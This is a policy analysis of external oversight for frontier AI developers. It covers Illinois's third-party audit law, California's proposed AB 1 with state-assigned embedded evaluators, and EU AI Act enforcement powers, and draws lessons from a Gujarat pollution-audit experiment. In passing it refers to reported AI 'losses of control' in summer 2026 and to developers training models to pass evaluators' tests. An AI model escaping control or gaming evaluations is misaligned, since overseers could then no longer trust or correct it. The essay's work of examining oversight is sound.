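The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This access should cover test logs and internal messages. The word "materials" less clearly covers staff interviews or new tests on an unreleased model, and a developer that wanted a narrow audit could argue that it excludes both.

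The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but may not make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The law doesn't require the state to approve the auditor or the developer to change auditors periodically. It also doesn't expressly ban an auditor from selling the same client other services, though a court could count such a contract as a financial interest.

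The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

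Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. An attorney general who wanted the full version would probably have to open an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so that copy should still exist.

A developer that skips the audit faces the same civil penalties as for other violations. The law has no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless or false report, and it doesn't require an auditor that discovers a lie to tell the state directly. Officials receive the finding in a copy redacted by the developer. The developer would struggle to redact an entire finding of non-compliance without drawing attention, but it could remove the details that show how serious the violation was.

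The 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out. Illinois's framework duty begins on the same day, and the law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may see little before late 2028 or 2029.

### California's proposal for evaluators inside developers

California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but has since started to prepare for audits. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An analysis for the California State Assembly, written while the first of these was still a bill, noted that California had not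 yet enacted any independent audit requirement. The new laws set standards for auditors but do not require anyone to hire them.

Newsom also appointed a group of experts to advise on whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Johnson (2026) wrote in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that the group was due to report in November. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

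AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, introduced on December 7, would require such evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, describes it in her official summary, *ASSURE Act* (2026), as a way to strengthen SB 53, because most of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from companies that chose to disclose them.

AB 1's strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53's main duties depend on revenue instead, so a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could escape them, but it would still have to accept evaluators under AB 1 if it spent that much.

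The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not pick a lenient one. An evaluator inside the company can also watch a test as staff run it, whereas an auditor who arrives a year later sees only the records staff kept. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, and the evaluators would be present during internal use, the stage outsiders know least about.

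AB 1 would also expand incident reporting to cover losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it. California's attorney general is still trying to get details of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI mentioned during his investigation, and a disclosure order might have produced them sooner.

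Much would depend on what the evaluators may inspect, whom they may tell and who pays them. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day may also come to share the staff's views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long faced this problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it moves them to another site after a maximum of about seven years. California could rotate its evaluators too, but because there are only a few frontier developers, each evaluator would soon know the secrets of several competitors.

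The bill must pass both houses of the Legislature, and Newsom's successor will decide whether to sign it. Congress could also block it by passing the FRONTIER Act. MLex (2026) reported in September that the act would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as transparency and third-party audits.

### The European Union's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

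The European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents and information are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or by other technical means. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

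The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a first violation in the three states. Even with a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected fine for the lie about testing could reach $30 million, compared with the $200,000 the developer saved. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the real figure would probably be much lower.

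The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. Under the state laws, an official who doubts a statement in a system card has to prove it false, whereas the Commission can ask the company a precise question and treat a false answer as a separate offense.

These powers also have gaps. The articles on general-purpose models do not mention searching a company's offices. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a prototype that a developer uses only in its own American laboratory. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, explains how developers can comply. Under the code, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Signatories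 send their risk reports to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

The AI Office opened a channel for encrypted, anonymous whistleblower reports in November 2025. The Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors, former staff and, under certain conditions, those who go to the press. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but might struggle to claim the directive's protections, which depend on the national laws of EU countries.

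Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 would delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not these powers. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are too new to have much record of use, and nobody yet knows how readily the Commission would fine a large American company.

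### What happened when auditors' clients stopped paying them

A common objection to audits like those in Illinois is that the audited company hires and pays the auditor. Auditors of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard approved accounts that turned out to be false before the companies collapsed. Brundage and colleagues cite both as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

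The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

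Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

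The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. The auditors could also measure smoke against a numerical limit, which is easier than judging whether a developer followed a framework. The findings still count against the Illinois rules, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to give the answer the client prefers, even if this year's fee does not depend on the audit's result.

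An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, started by their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. This would stop any single company from withholding an auditor's pay. But if the Forum also chose the auditors, the auditors would still have to please the companies as a group. A public body could instead hold the money and assign the auditors, which is closer to what the researchers did in Gujarat.

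Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Illinois could adopt Gujarat's practice of repeat measurements at modest cost by hiring a second team each year to recheck part of one developer's audit.

### Too few auditors, no agreed standards, and leaks

Few people outside the developers know how to assess a frontier model, and demand for them is about to rise. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". But there are few developers to audit. If six developers needed ten auditors each, 60 people could do the work, and auditing firms could bring in specialists for particular tasks. Strict independence rules would worsen the shortage. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors,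 but the people best able to spot a misleading test have often just left a company that ran one.

The lack of standards is a more serious problem for audits that certify safety than for audits that check a company's claims about its tests. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors of frontier AI have barely begun to agree on any. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in an earlier guide that the science was too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe (UK AISI). Nobody knows enough to certify that today either. Even without a mature science of AI safety, an auditor can check whether a company ran the test it described, on the version it named, and got the result it published. Site visits found errors of this kind in the Toxics Release Inventory, even though the visitors took no measurements of their own.

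Audits also go out of date. A developer may change a model within days of an audit, and Illinois requires only one a year. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Embedded evaluators could carry out these reviews more easily than a firm that visits once a year.

Developers reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets or become a target for thieves, since someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. But an auditor can read test logs on the company's premises without taking a copy of the weights, and financial auditors have handled sensitive records for decades. Illinois lets a developer ban copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on site. A company could abuse the limits on copying and notes, because an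 auditor can't compare thousands of test results from memory.

Evaluators need secrecy too, because a developer that can see which questions an evaluator puts to its model can train the next version to answer them well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluator also has privacy from the developer. The Illinois law protects the developer's confidential information from the auditor, but has no rule to keep the auditor's tests from the developer.
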